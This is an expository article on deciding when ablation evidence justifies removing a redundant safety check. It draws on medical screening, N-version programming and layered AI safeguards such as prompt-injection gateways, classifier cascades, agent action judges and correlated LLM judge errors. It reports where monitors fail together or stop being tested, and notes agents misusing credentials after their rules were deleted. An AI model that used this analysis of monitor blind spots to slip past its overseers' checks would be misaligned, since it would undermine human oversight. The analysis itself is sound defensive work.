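# When ablation evidence justifies removing a redundant safety check

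## Safety checks, redundancy and ablation

A safety check is any step, automatic or human, that can stop or alter an action because it looks dangerous. Chemical plants, reactors, hospitals and companies that serve AI models usually run several checks on the same cases, so that one may catch a hazard that another misses. An engineer reviewing a year of records will often find that one check, B, changed almost no outcomes because another check, A, also stopped nearly everything that B stopped. The team may then ask whether it can remove B.

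The evidence for removing a redundant safety check usually comes from an ablation, in which the team switches off one part of the system in a test, in replayed logs or in service, and records what changes. Builders of AI safeguards do this routinely. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, looked at 19 layered defences against prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text that an AI model will read) and found that the builders of 16 had measured what the layers contribute by removing or isolating components.

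Teams usually have practical reasons for wanting to remove a check. Each automatic check takes computing power and adds delay, and human reviewers who must approve too many harmless requests get tired and stop reading them. Checks also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about lab results or symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more precise filter, introduced in August, cut those diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic kept the check but narrowed it, an option that a team can overlook if it considers only whether to keep or remove a check.

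### Misses, false alarms and unique catches

A check can make two kinds of error: a miss, where it lets a harmful case through, and a false alarm, where it stops a harmless one. The most useful count for deciding whether to remove a check is its number of unique catches, the harmful cases that only it stops, because these would get through if the check were gone.

A safety check is redundant if it is meant to catch harms that another check is also meant to catch. Engineers use the word without the suggestion of waste it carries in everyday English. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call protections redundant when each is meant to be sufficient alone, and they show that the benefit of having several depends heavily on whether they fail together. If ten protections each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once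 only one time in ten billion. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Correlated failure lies between these extremes, with checks missing the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently.

### Any-flag and all-flag arrangements

The effect of removing B depends on how the system combines the checks' verdicts. An any-flag system blocks a case if at least one check flags it, while an all-flag system blocks it only if every check does. Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests, and Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) work out the consequences in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. Suppose A catches a share *a* of harmful cases, B catches a share *b*, and they err independently. The any-flag pair then catches *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, the all-flag pair catches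 *ab*, and each check alone falls between the two. The any-flag pair also clears the fewest harmless cases, and the all-flag pair clears the most.

The direction of the effect of removing a check does not depend on whether the checks are independent. An any-flag pair stops every case that either A or B flags. If B is removed and nothing else changes, the system stops the same cases or fewer, so misses can only rise or stay level, and false alarms can only fall or stay level. An all-flag pair stops only the cases that both checks flag, so removing B makes the system stop the same cases or more. False alarms can then rise, and misses can fall.

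*Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* calculates how pairs of rapid tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, would perform in pregnant women in Colombia, using each test's individual results. If a positive result on either test counted as an infection, the pairs would catch 92.4% to 98.7% of infections and correctly clear 97.5% to 99.6% of uninfected women. If both tests had to be positive, the pairs would catch fewer infections (86.1% to 96.2%) but clear more uninfected women (99.7% to 100%).

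All-flag arrangements are easy to overlook in software because engineers often build them to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters for an AI model in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse. An engineer who removed the cheap stage and sent everything to the expensive one would still catch everything the two stages caught together, but would pay more for computing and perhaps get more false alarms.

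### A two-check example

A hypothetical pipeline handles 10 million requests a month, 100 of them harmful. Checks A and B each catch 90 of the 100, and the pipeline flags a request if either check does. For simplicity, neither check ever flags a harmless request.

If A and B fail independently, A misses 10 harmful requests a month and B catches 9 of them. B changes only 9 of 10 million decisions, but removing it raises the monthly misses from 1 to 10. If B instead misses exactly the requests that A misses, it changes no decisions, and 10 harmful requests get through with or without it. A dashboard that reports the share of decisions B changed would show 0.00009% in the first case and 0% in the second, and most dashboards would round both to zero.

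| Arrangement | How A and B fail | Decisions B changes | Misses with both | Misses without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | Independently | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Any-flag | On the same requests | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All-flag | Independently | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| All-flag | On the same requests | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In both rows with independent failures, removing B changes nine decisions, but with opposite effects. The any-flag pipeline lets through nine harmful requests that B had stopped, while the all-flag pipeline stops nine that A had flagged and B had let through.

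*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested real safety checks, alone and in pairs, on 560 actions that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) should not have been able to take. It counted a referral to a human as a catch. A layer of fixed rules missed about 75 actions, and a judge, meaning a language model asked for a verdict, missed about 59. Together they missed 7, close to what independence predicts. Two judges that each missed about 59 missed 29 together, when independence predicts 6. Removing the rules from the first pair would therefore raise misses from 7 to about 59, while removing one judge from the second would raise them from 29 to about 59. The rules were the more valuable partner for a judge, even though they missed more actions on their own. The test included no attacker who adapted to the checks, so these figures give no assurance against one.

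### Four kinds of ablation evidence

In a benchmark run, the team puts a fixed set of labelled cases through the system with the check and again without it. Because the labels identify the harmful cases, the team can count misses directly, including those that no check caught. A seeded test, which plants known hazards to see which checks catch them, also allows a direct count and can be run inside a working system.

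The result of an ablation depends on how the team switches the check off. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied their own gateway, BARBICAN, which screens the tool calls of AI agents and sends borderline inputs to a neural classifier. They switched the classifier off in three ways, using the same 25,000 prompts. When the borderline inputs passed as if allowed, 674 decisions changed. When the inputs stayed unresolved, which in this gateway blocks most of them, 135 changed. Under the gateway's own fallback, which treats a missing ruling as "malicious", 12 changed. They also recommend a test that keeps the classifier in place but fixes its answer, first as always "malicious" and then as always "benign". This test showed that the classifier's rulings could affect at most 152 decisions.

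A benchmark can also leave a check untested if an earlier check stops every attack first. *MutMem* (2026), a paper on protecting the stored memory of AI agents, reports a test in which planted malicious records reached the agent's selection for 94 of 100 targets. A signed label on each stored record removed all of them. A later layer, built to withhold suspect records, therefore had none to act on, so the paper gives no estimate of that layer's value rather than reporting it as zero.

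If a system logged each check's verdict separately, an analyst can use the logs to recompute past decisions without B and list every case whose outcome changes. This uses the real mix of cases and puts nobody at risk. But the logs rarely record whether a request was actually harmful. A request that both checks passed looks the same in the log whether it was harmless or disastrous, and there is no record of what a request B blocked would have done, so someone has to examine the changed cases by hand. Many systems also stop at the first flag, so there may be no verdict from A on the requests B blocked. Shadow running, in which a check records its verdicts without acting on them, supplies these missing verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on live traffic for a month and found that it would have flagged 0.05% of it, though this rate doesn't show how many of the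 flags were correct.

A team can serve a live group without check B and observe the consequences, including how users and attackers behave once B is gone. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but rare harms make it slow. If the two-check pipeline served 1% of its traffic without B, that group would contain one harmful request a month. A would miss such a request about once in ten months, and someone would still have to notice the miss. Few teams will expose people to a hazard for the sake of a measurement. The nearest example among AI companies involves differences in access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered to everyone with strong safeguards, as Fable, and to organisations that apply through verification programmes, as Mythos. Anthropic vets the second group, so a clean record there would be weak evidence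 about the general public.

An accidental outage is an unplanned ablation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports one that lasted eleven months. Outages can cover far more traffic than any team would deliberately expose, and if nobody knows the check is down, people don't change their behaviour because of it. But nobody selects the group or decides in advance what to record, and the contractors in this case are not a representative sample of the public.

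### The argument for removal, set out as premises

Stripped down, the case for retiring B runs like this:

1. With B switched off, almost no decisions changed.
2. The ablation would have revealed the harm that B alone prevents.
3. Few changed decisions mean little harm prevented.
4. B was working, and its verdicts could affect the outcome, when the team tested it.
5. Future cases, and A's performance on them, will resemble those in the test.
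6. Keeping B costs more than the harm it prevents.

Therefore the team should remove B.

The ablation directly establishes only the first premise, and even that depends on what "off" means. The other premises need separate evidence. Whether the ablation could have revealed the harm depends on which of the four kinds of ablation it was and whether any harmful cases reached B. Few changed decisions don't always mean little harm, because in the two-check example a difference of nine decisions in 10 million is the difference between one miss and ten.

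Removing a broken check also changes no decisions, so the premise that B was working is easy to forget. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that a barrier can appear available while it contains a hidden internal fault. It treats the chance of detecting such a fault before the barrier is next needed as a separate quantity. A team that finds B broken has learned nothing about what a repaired B would catch. Repairing B may not help either, if the fault lies in how the system uses B's output. BARBICAN's classifier ran with a faulty setting, but neither correcting it nor substituting a much stronger classifier changed the gateway's decisions much. The gateway's release rules were so strict that no classifier ruling, however accurate, could have released a harmless prompt.

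Distribution shift, a change in the cases a system meets, threatens the premise about the future because past results no longer describe those cases. A change in the system itself can do similar damage. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an AI agent four overlapping written rules against using another person's login credentials. They then tried deleting the rules one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the agent solved more of a batch of test tasks. In one run, the procedure also checked every relevant task in the batch for new harm, found none, and accepted three deletions in a row. The resulting agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, but a weaker model following the same remaining instructions did so in 57.5%. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%, so losing the spare rules mattered only for some replacement models, and the original test could not have shown which.

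Weighing the harm of removing the check against the benefit comes last because it requires an estimate of harm, which the ablation may not have supplied, and an understanding of what each miss involves. Nine more misses a month may be acceptable in exchange for a faster service if each is a spam message, and clearly unacceptable if each is a toxic release.

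## Why a useful check can change very few decisions

A check makes a unique catch only when a harmful case arrives and every other check misses it. Both events may be rare, so even an excellent check can change almost nothing. In an any-flag system, the rate of unique catches is the product of three shares:

- *h*, the share of all cases that are harmful
- *m*, the share of those harmful cases that the other checks miss
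- *c*, the share of those misses that B catches

In the two-check example with independent failures, *h* is 100 in 10 million, *m* is 10% and *c* is 90%. Their product is 9 in 10 million, which matches the nine decisions B changes each month. The table shows what happens if one factor at a time falls to a tenth of its value.

| Change to the example | Harmful requests a month | Share A misses | Share of A's misses that B catches | B's unique catches a month |
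|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Fewer harmful requests | 10 | 10% | 90% | 0.9 |
| A improves | 100 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| B is a worse check | 100 | 10% | 9% | 0.9 |

The last three rows give the same count, so a team that looks only at the count can't tell which row applies to it. Only the third factor, *c*, describes B. If attackers lose interest for a few months, or if A gets better, B's count drops to about one a month even though B still catches 90% of what A misses.

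B's overall catch rate is a poor substitute for *c*. B catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests in both versions of the two-check example, but *c* is 90% if the checks fail independently and zero if they miss the same requests. In Yang's test of real checks, the fixed rules missed more actions on their own than a judge did. But when each was paired with another judge, *c* was roughly 88% for the rules and 51% for the judge.

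Real checks also change decisions by stopping harmless cases that no other check would have stopped. If B stopped one harmless request in 10,000, it would change about 1,000 more decisions a month, and its nine unique catches would be less than 1% of the total. The count of changed decisions can therefore understate a check's value, or overstate it when the check mostly blocks legitimate work.

### What a count of zero leaves open

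Sometimes the logs contain no unique catches by B. Doctors face a similar problem when none of their patients has yet had a particular complication, and many of them use the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) sets out the rule. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/*n*.

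*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explains where the 3 comes from. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which there would still be no events 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For *n* above about 30, this is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

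Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series. They thought that surgeons who had called one of these operations the method of choice based on a single small series had done so too early.

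Suppose the two-check pipeline handles 10 million requests in a month and B makes no unique catch. By the rule of three, the upper bound on B's unique-catch rate is 3 in 10 million, or three harmful requests a month that only B would stop. A year without a unique catch would lower the bound to three a year. Whether three a month is negligible depends on how much harm each request would cause.

This first calculation treats every request as a trial and bounds the product of the three factors. It is weak evidence about B itself, because most of those 10 million requests gave B nothing to catch. Suppose the team knows, perhaps from a later investigation, that A missed 10 harmful requests that month and B caught none of them. With those 10 trials, the exact formula puts the upper bound on *c* at 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so B could catch a quarter of A's misses in the long run and still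 catch none of these 10 about one time in twenty. (The shortcut would give 30%, which is why Eypasch and colleagues reserve it for larger samples.) Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 of A's misses with no catch by B, or about six months of traffic, and getting it below 1% would take 299, or about two and a half years.

Those figures hold only if the trials are independent, and attacks often aren't. If all 10 missed requests were copies of one attack, B has had only one trial, and the upper bound on *c* is 95%. A team should count distinct attacks, as best it can, before applying the rule.

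The rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, but leaves out whatever else the team knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) criticises it for this, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which doctors give patients before a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk.

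Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior, a statement of what someone believed before seeing the data. In their prior, the new agent's expected risk is about the same as the old agent's, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%. The drawback of this method is that the answer depends on the prior, and depends on it heavily when the count is zero. Even the priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give quite different results.

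### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures *c* faster than waiting for real attacks, because every planted case is harmful, which in effect sets *h* to 100%. If the team plants only hazards that it has already seen A miss, *m* is also 100%, and the share that B catches directly measures *c*. If B caught 270 of 300 such hazards, the estimate would be 90%, give or take about 3 percentage points. The two-check pipeline would take 30 months of live traffic to supply 300 of A's misses.

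Planted hazards can test people as well as software, and one such test of human approval had 1,053 participants. In a live system, the team must make sure a planted hazard does no damage if every check misses it, for instance by sending the payment to a dummy account. The team should also avoid warning the people being tested, because they will read more carefully if they expect a planted hazard.

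The weakness of the method is that planted hazards may not resemble real ones. Suppose B catches 95% of familiar attacks and 20% of new kinds. A team that builds its test from old incident reports might plant nine familiar attacks for every new one and measure *c* at 87.5%. If the attacks that get past A in service include nine new ones for every familiar one, the true figure is 27.5%.

Testers may also make B look worse than it is by inventing attacks that are harder to catch than any the system will meet. Reporting the catch rate separately for each kind of hazard helps, because readers can then reweight the results when the mix of hazards changes. Planting variants of hazards that A recently missed in service also helps, though these include only the misses that somebody noticed.

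### Missing outcomes

Testers know the correct answers in a seeded test because they planted the cases, but when a check blocks a request in live traffic, nobody learns whether the request would have done harm.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty for bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. The judge's decisions therefore determine which cases have known outcomes, so those cases are not a random sample. Anyone testing whether an algorithm would decide better than the judge has no outcomes for the defendants whom the judge detained but the algorithm would release.

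B's record also doesn't show whether the requests it blocked were harmful. This didn't matter in the two-check example because we assumed that neither check raises false alarms. Without that assumption, if B alone blocked nine requests, any of them could have been false alarms. If reviewers decide that three were harmful, B made three unique catches.

Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples mostly work by giving more weight to the observed cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that these corrections often fail here, even if the data record everything that influenced the decision. They can fail, for example, when B always blocks a certain kind of request and A never does, because there are no released requests of that kind to give weight to. Human checks add another problem, because a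 reviewer may have stopped a request for a reason that was never logged, so two requests with identical records can differ in how dangerous they were.

Medical researchers face a version of this problem, called verification bias, when they evaluate a screening test. If people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, many of the cases that the test missed are never found, and the test appears to catch a larger share of disease than it does. Unbound Medicine's *Fecal immunochemical testing more sensitive than guaiac testing* reviews a study of two kinds of stool test in nearly 6,000 patients. The reviewer wanted a more rigorous study, free of this bias, before recommending routine use of the newer test.

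Examining everyone, whatever their test result, solves this problem. Relias Media's *Is it Worthwhile to do a Single Fecal Occult Blood Test?* describes a study in which all 2,665 adults had a colonoscopy, an inspection of the bowel with a camera, as well as two forms of stool testing, so the researchers could count misses and false alarms directly. Among the 1,656 people found to have no growths, testing six samples collected at home gave a false alarm for 6.1%, compared with 2.5% for testing one sample from a doctor's examination.

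Few safety teams can examine every request. If one harmful request in 10 million slips past both checks, an auditor who reads 10,000 passed requests chosen at random has about one chance in 1,000 of finding it. Reviewing blocked requests is a better use of the auditor's time, because there are fewer of them and the review shows how many of the requests that only B blocked were harmful. For software agents, a team can sometimes run a blocked action in an isolated copy of the system to see what it would have done.

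### Comparing the harm prevented with the cost

Once a team has estimated B's unique catches, it should keep B if the expected harm that B prevents is greater than the burden of keeping it. The expected harm prevented is the expected number of unique catches multiplied by the average harm of a miss. The burden includes computing, staff time, delay and the legitimate work that B blocks.

Suppose B, in the two-check example, costs $20,000 a month in total and catches nine harmful requests a month that the other check misses. If those requests are spam that costs $50 each to clean up, B prevents $450 of harm a month and the team should remove it. If they are fraudulent payments that lose $10,000 each, the same nine catches prevent $90,000 of harm a month and the team should keep B. B breaks even if each miss would cost about $2,200.

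The rule is harder to apply if B has made no unique catches, as in the month when A missed 10 fraudulent payments and B caught none of them. The rule uses the expected number of catches. If the team had started by treating every value of *c* from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected value of *c* after 10 failures would be one in twelve, or about 8%. B's catches would then be worth roughly $8,300 a month, and the team would remove B. A cautious team might instead use the upper bound of 26%, which gives 2.6 catches a month, worth $26,000, and keep B, but that would misapply the rule.

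Winkler and colleagues give a real example of a "conservative" bound pushing a decision the wrong way. A newborn named Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at up to 3 in 13,000, and with that figure the chance that Casey had the disorder is 1.8%. With the expected false-alarm rate, which they worked out with the help of medical experts, the chance is 5.3%. Overstating the false-alarm rate made the disorder look less likely, so a cautious input can produce a less cautious answer.

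*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining probabilities that each come from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the rule's nominal 5% level. A team that multiplied upper bounds for *h*, *m* and *c* would get a number with no clear meaning.

The expected value of 8% rests on very little evidence. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of *c* near 0 and 100%, leads to about 4.5% from the same 10 failures. Choosing between these figures wouldn't change the decision in the fraud case, where B would be worth removing, or in a case where each miss cost $1 million, where B would be worth keeping despite never having caught anything. But if earlier seeded tests had put *c* at 88%, the chance of 10 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the team should suspect that its planted hazards were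 unrealistic or that B has stopped working.

The rule also treats a single loss of $1 million as equal to a hundred losses of $10,000. People who buy insurance don't treat them as equal, and a company that one large loss could ruin has good reason to pay more than the expected harm to avoid that loss. Baker (1999) makes this point about medical tests in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*. He describes their benefit as a reduction in risk for everyone who takes them, including the great majority who turn out to be healthy.

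### The sixth stool test

The best-known calculation of what one more redundant check is worth comes from cancer screening. In the mid-1970s the American Cancer Society recommended six tests for hidden blood in a patient's stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. The test used guaiac, a tree resin that changes colour on contact with blood. A positive result at any round sent the patient for further examination, and a negative result led to the next round, so the six rounds formed an any-flag arrangement. Neuhauser and Lewicki asked what the last round added in a 1975 paper, *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?*

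They considered 10,000 people, 72 of whom had cancer. They assumed that each round caught 11 out of 12 of the cancers still undetected, independently of the earlier rounds. The test gave false alarms to 3% of healthy people, and the costs included the follow-up examinations for these. The figures below are from Baker's reworking of theirs, rounded.

| Round | Extra cost of the round | Extra cancers found | Cost per extra cancer found |
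|---|---|---|---|
| First | $77,600 | 66 | $1,200 |
| Second | $30,200 | 5.5 | $5,500 |
| Third | $22,500 | 0.46 | $49,000 |
| Fourth | $17,900 | 0.038 | $470,000 |
| Fifth | $15,000 | 0.0032 | $4.7 million |
| Sixth | $12,500 | 0.00027 | $47 million |

Six rounds together cost $175,749 and find practically all 72 cancers, an average of $2,441 per cancer. This average doesn't show how little the last round adds, because the first round found nearly all the cancers. The relevant figure for deciding whether to keep a round is its marginal cost, which is the extra cost of the round divided by the extra cancers it finds. Baker's version of the decision rule is to put a value on a detected cancer and stop at the last round whose marginal cost is below that value.

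The sixth round is as good a check as the first, because its *c* is still 11 in 12. But its *m* is much smaller, since only one cancer in about 249,000 gets past five rounds. Ablating the sixth round would therefore change almost no decisions, and on these assumptions the team would be right to drop it. Donaldson, Currie and Mitton (2002), in *Cost effectiveness analysis in health care*, draw that conclusion from the example. They would keep screening but with fewer rounds, and spend the money saved where it would do patients more good. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society reduced its recommended number of tests after the paper appeared.

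Brown and Burrows (1990) rejected the $47 million figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, subtitled "$47 Million that never was". Gatsonis (1990) said it was "time to move on to new grounds" in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, a comment in the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*.

The figure is fragile because it depends on the fifth power of an assumed miss rate. If each round caught half of the cancers that reached it instead of 11 in 12, the sixth round would find about 1.1 cancers per 10,000 people. At the same cost for the round, that is roughly $11,000 per cancer, about one four-thousandth of the original estimate. An error about how well the first five rounds work can therefore determine whether the sixth seems absurdly expensive or reasonable.

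The assumption of independence is just as important, but an error in it would make fewer rounds worth keeping. Some early cancers may never bleed. If the one in 12 that the first round misses are all of this kind, no later round will find them, and the other five rounds add cost without detecting any more cancers. The distinction between average and marginal cost still holds after either correction, but the number of rounds worth keeping could be one, two or all six, depending on facts about bleeding and test accuracy that were assumed in the cost calculation.

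The colonoscopy study that Relias Media describes avoided those assumptions by examining everyone's bowel directly. It concluded that doctors should not rely on a single stool test alone to screen for bowel cancer. However, the single test used a sample from a rectal examination, while the six tests used samples collected at home, so the study doesn't isolate the value of repeating the same test.

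## Correlated and independent failure

The value of a sixth stool test depended on whether the tests missed the same cancers, and the value of any redundant check depends on the same thing. Suppose A misses a share *p* of harmful cases and B misses a share *q*. The share that both miss is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the value expected if the two checks fail independently. In the second, ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, and negative if B does better than usual on the cases that A misses. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same formula but calls the whole second term the covariance.

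In the two-check example, both miss rates are 10%. With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.3 × 9%, or 3.7%. Both checks then miss 3.7 of the 100 harmful requests a month instead of 1, and B's unique catches fall from 9 to 6.3. (In an all-flag pair, the same correlation helps, because misses fall from 19 to 16.3.)

Correlation between two checks' misses matters more when each check misses few harmful cases. If each misses 1% of them and the misses are independent, both checks will miss 1 harmful case in 10,000. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 31 in 10,000.

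B can add nothing even when the correlation between its misses and A's is well below 1. If A misses 1% of cases and B misses 10%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.3, because at that point B misses everything that A misses. If both missed 10%, the same correlation would mean that B catches 63% of A's misses. A team should therefore report *c*, the share of A's misses that B catches, as well as the correlation.

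Estimating either figure takes many harmful cases. In a test with 100 harmful cases, two independent checks that each miss 10% would both miss the same three or more cases about 8% of the time. If the checks' misses had a correlation of 0.3, both would miss the same case at most once about 11% of the time. It is therefore easy to mistake one pair for the other in a test of that size.

### Why separately built checks fail together

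One way to seek independence is to have separate teams build the checks. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other and the system takes a vote among the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that we should still expect such programs to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

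The difficulty of an input can be defined as the share of all programs teams might write that would fail on it. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. If the first program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail on it too.

The average chance that both checks fail is the mean of the squared difficulty, which equals the squared mean difficulty plus the variance in difficulty. The variance is zero, and the failures are independent, only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

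The gap is much larger if a few cases are very hard. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of missing any given case among 90% of harmful cases, and a 91% chance among the other 10%. Each check's overall miss rate is 10%, as in the two-check example. The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3%.

Of 100 harmful requests, A misses about 10, and 9.1 of those are hard. B catches 99% of the easy requests that A misses but only 9% of the hard ones, so it catches about 1.7 of the 10 instead of the 9 it would catch if the two checks failed independently.

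Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe this kind of dependence. In the example, the correlation is zero among the easy requests and zero among the hard ones, but about 0.81 overall. The overall correlation would change if attackers sent more or fewer hard requests, even if the checks themselves stayed the same.

They also calculated how the effect could weaken a voting system. In one example, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With a plausible spread of difficulty, reaching that level would take seventeen programs. The numbers were hypothetical, since nobody had yet measured how difficulty varied in practice.

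### Checks that are weak on different cases

The result depends on both teams finding the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that a case can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the difficulty of cases under one method and under the other. The covariance can be negative, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

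Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful requests are hard for A and easy for B, another 10 are hard for B and easy for A, and the remaining 80 are easy for both. "Hard" and "easy" again mean miss rates of 91% and 1%. Each check still misses 10 requests a month.

| Which requests are hard | Both miss | B's unique catches |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| The same ones for A and B | 8.3 | 1.7 |
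| Different ones for A and B | 0.2 | 9.8 |

A weak check of a different kind can therefore be worth more than a strong one of the same kind. In the second row, adding B reduces misses from 10 to 8.3. A check that missed 80% of harmful requests, but did so independently of A, would reduce them to 8. It would look terrible in a test of each check on its own. (It might also raise more false alarms, which the comparison leaves out.)

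Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may be so much worse on average that the pair does worse than two products of the better method. They also see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They do think it reasonable to believe that the hard cases always differ somewhat between methods, which makes Eckhardt and Lee's result the pessimistic extreme.

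Diversity can also shrink over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs less different. The same could happen to A and B if a safety team tuned them against the same list of past incidents. Both checks would improve, but the cases they still missed might overlap more.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

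*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

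The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. The California program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.59, because the California program also failed on 613 other inputs.

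Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer that rounds. At least two programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Of two programs with this fault, one failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first also failed on all 37 of those inputs. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

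Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that the acceptance tests were too small, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair.

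In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson noted that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the Los Angeles group had not tested statistically whether failures coincided. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs ran such a test and also rejected independence. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of those critics, John Kelly, took part in the study.

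The reply is convincing about independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which takes up the same question for programs written by AI, cites a partial replication by Hatton on a different problem that also failed to find independence. Redundancy still helped on average in Knight and Leveson's own data, where single programs failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000 and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on an average of 0.4 in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't show whether a particular backup is worth keeping. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, which makes *c* about 70%.

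### Shared errors among language models

Many AI safety checks are now language models that judge the output of other language models. These models may make correlated mistakes even though different companies train them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give about 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

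Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong, so these figures don't give the correlation in the joint-miss formula. A check that can only allow or block has one wrong answer for each case, so two such checks that are both wrong always agree. The finding is still a reason to suspect that the models share misconceptions.

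Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models are right or wrong together, minus the agreement expected from their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

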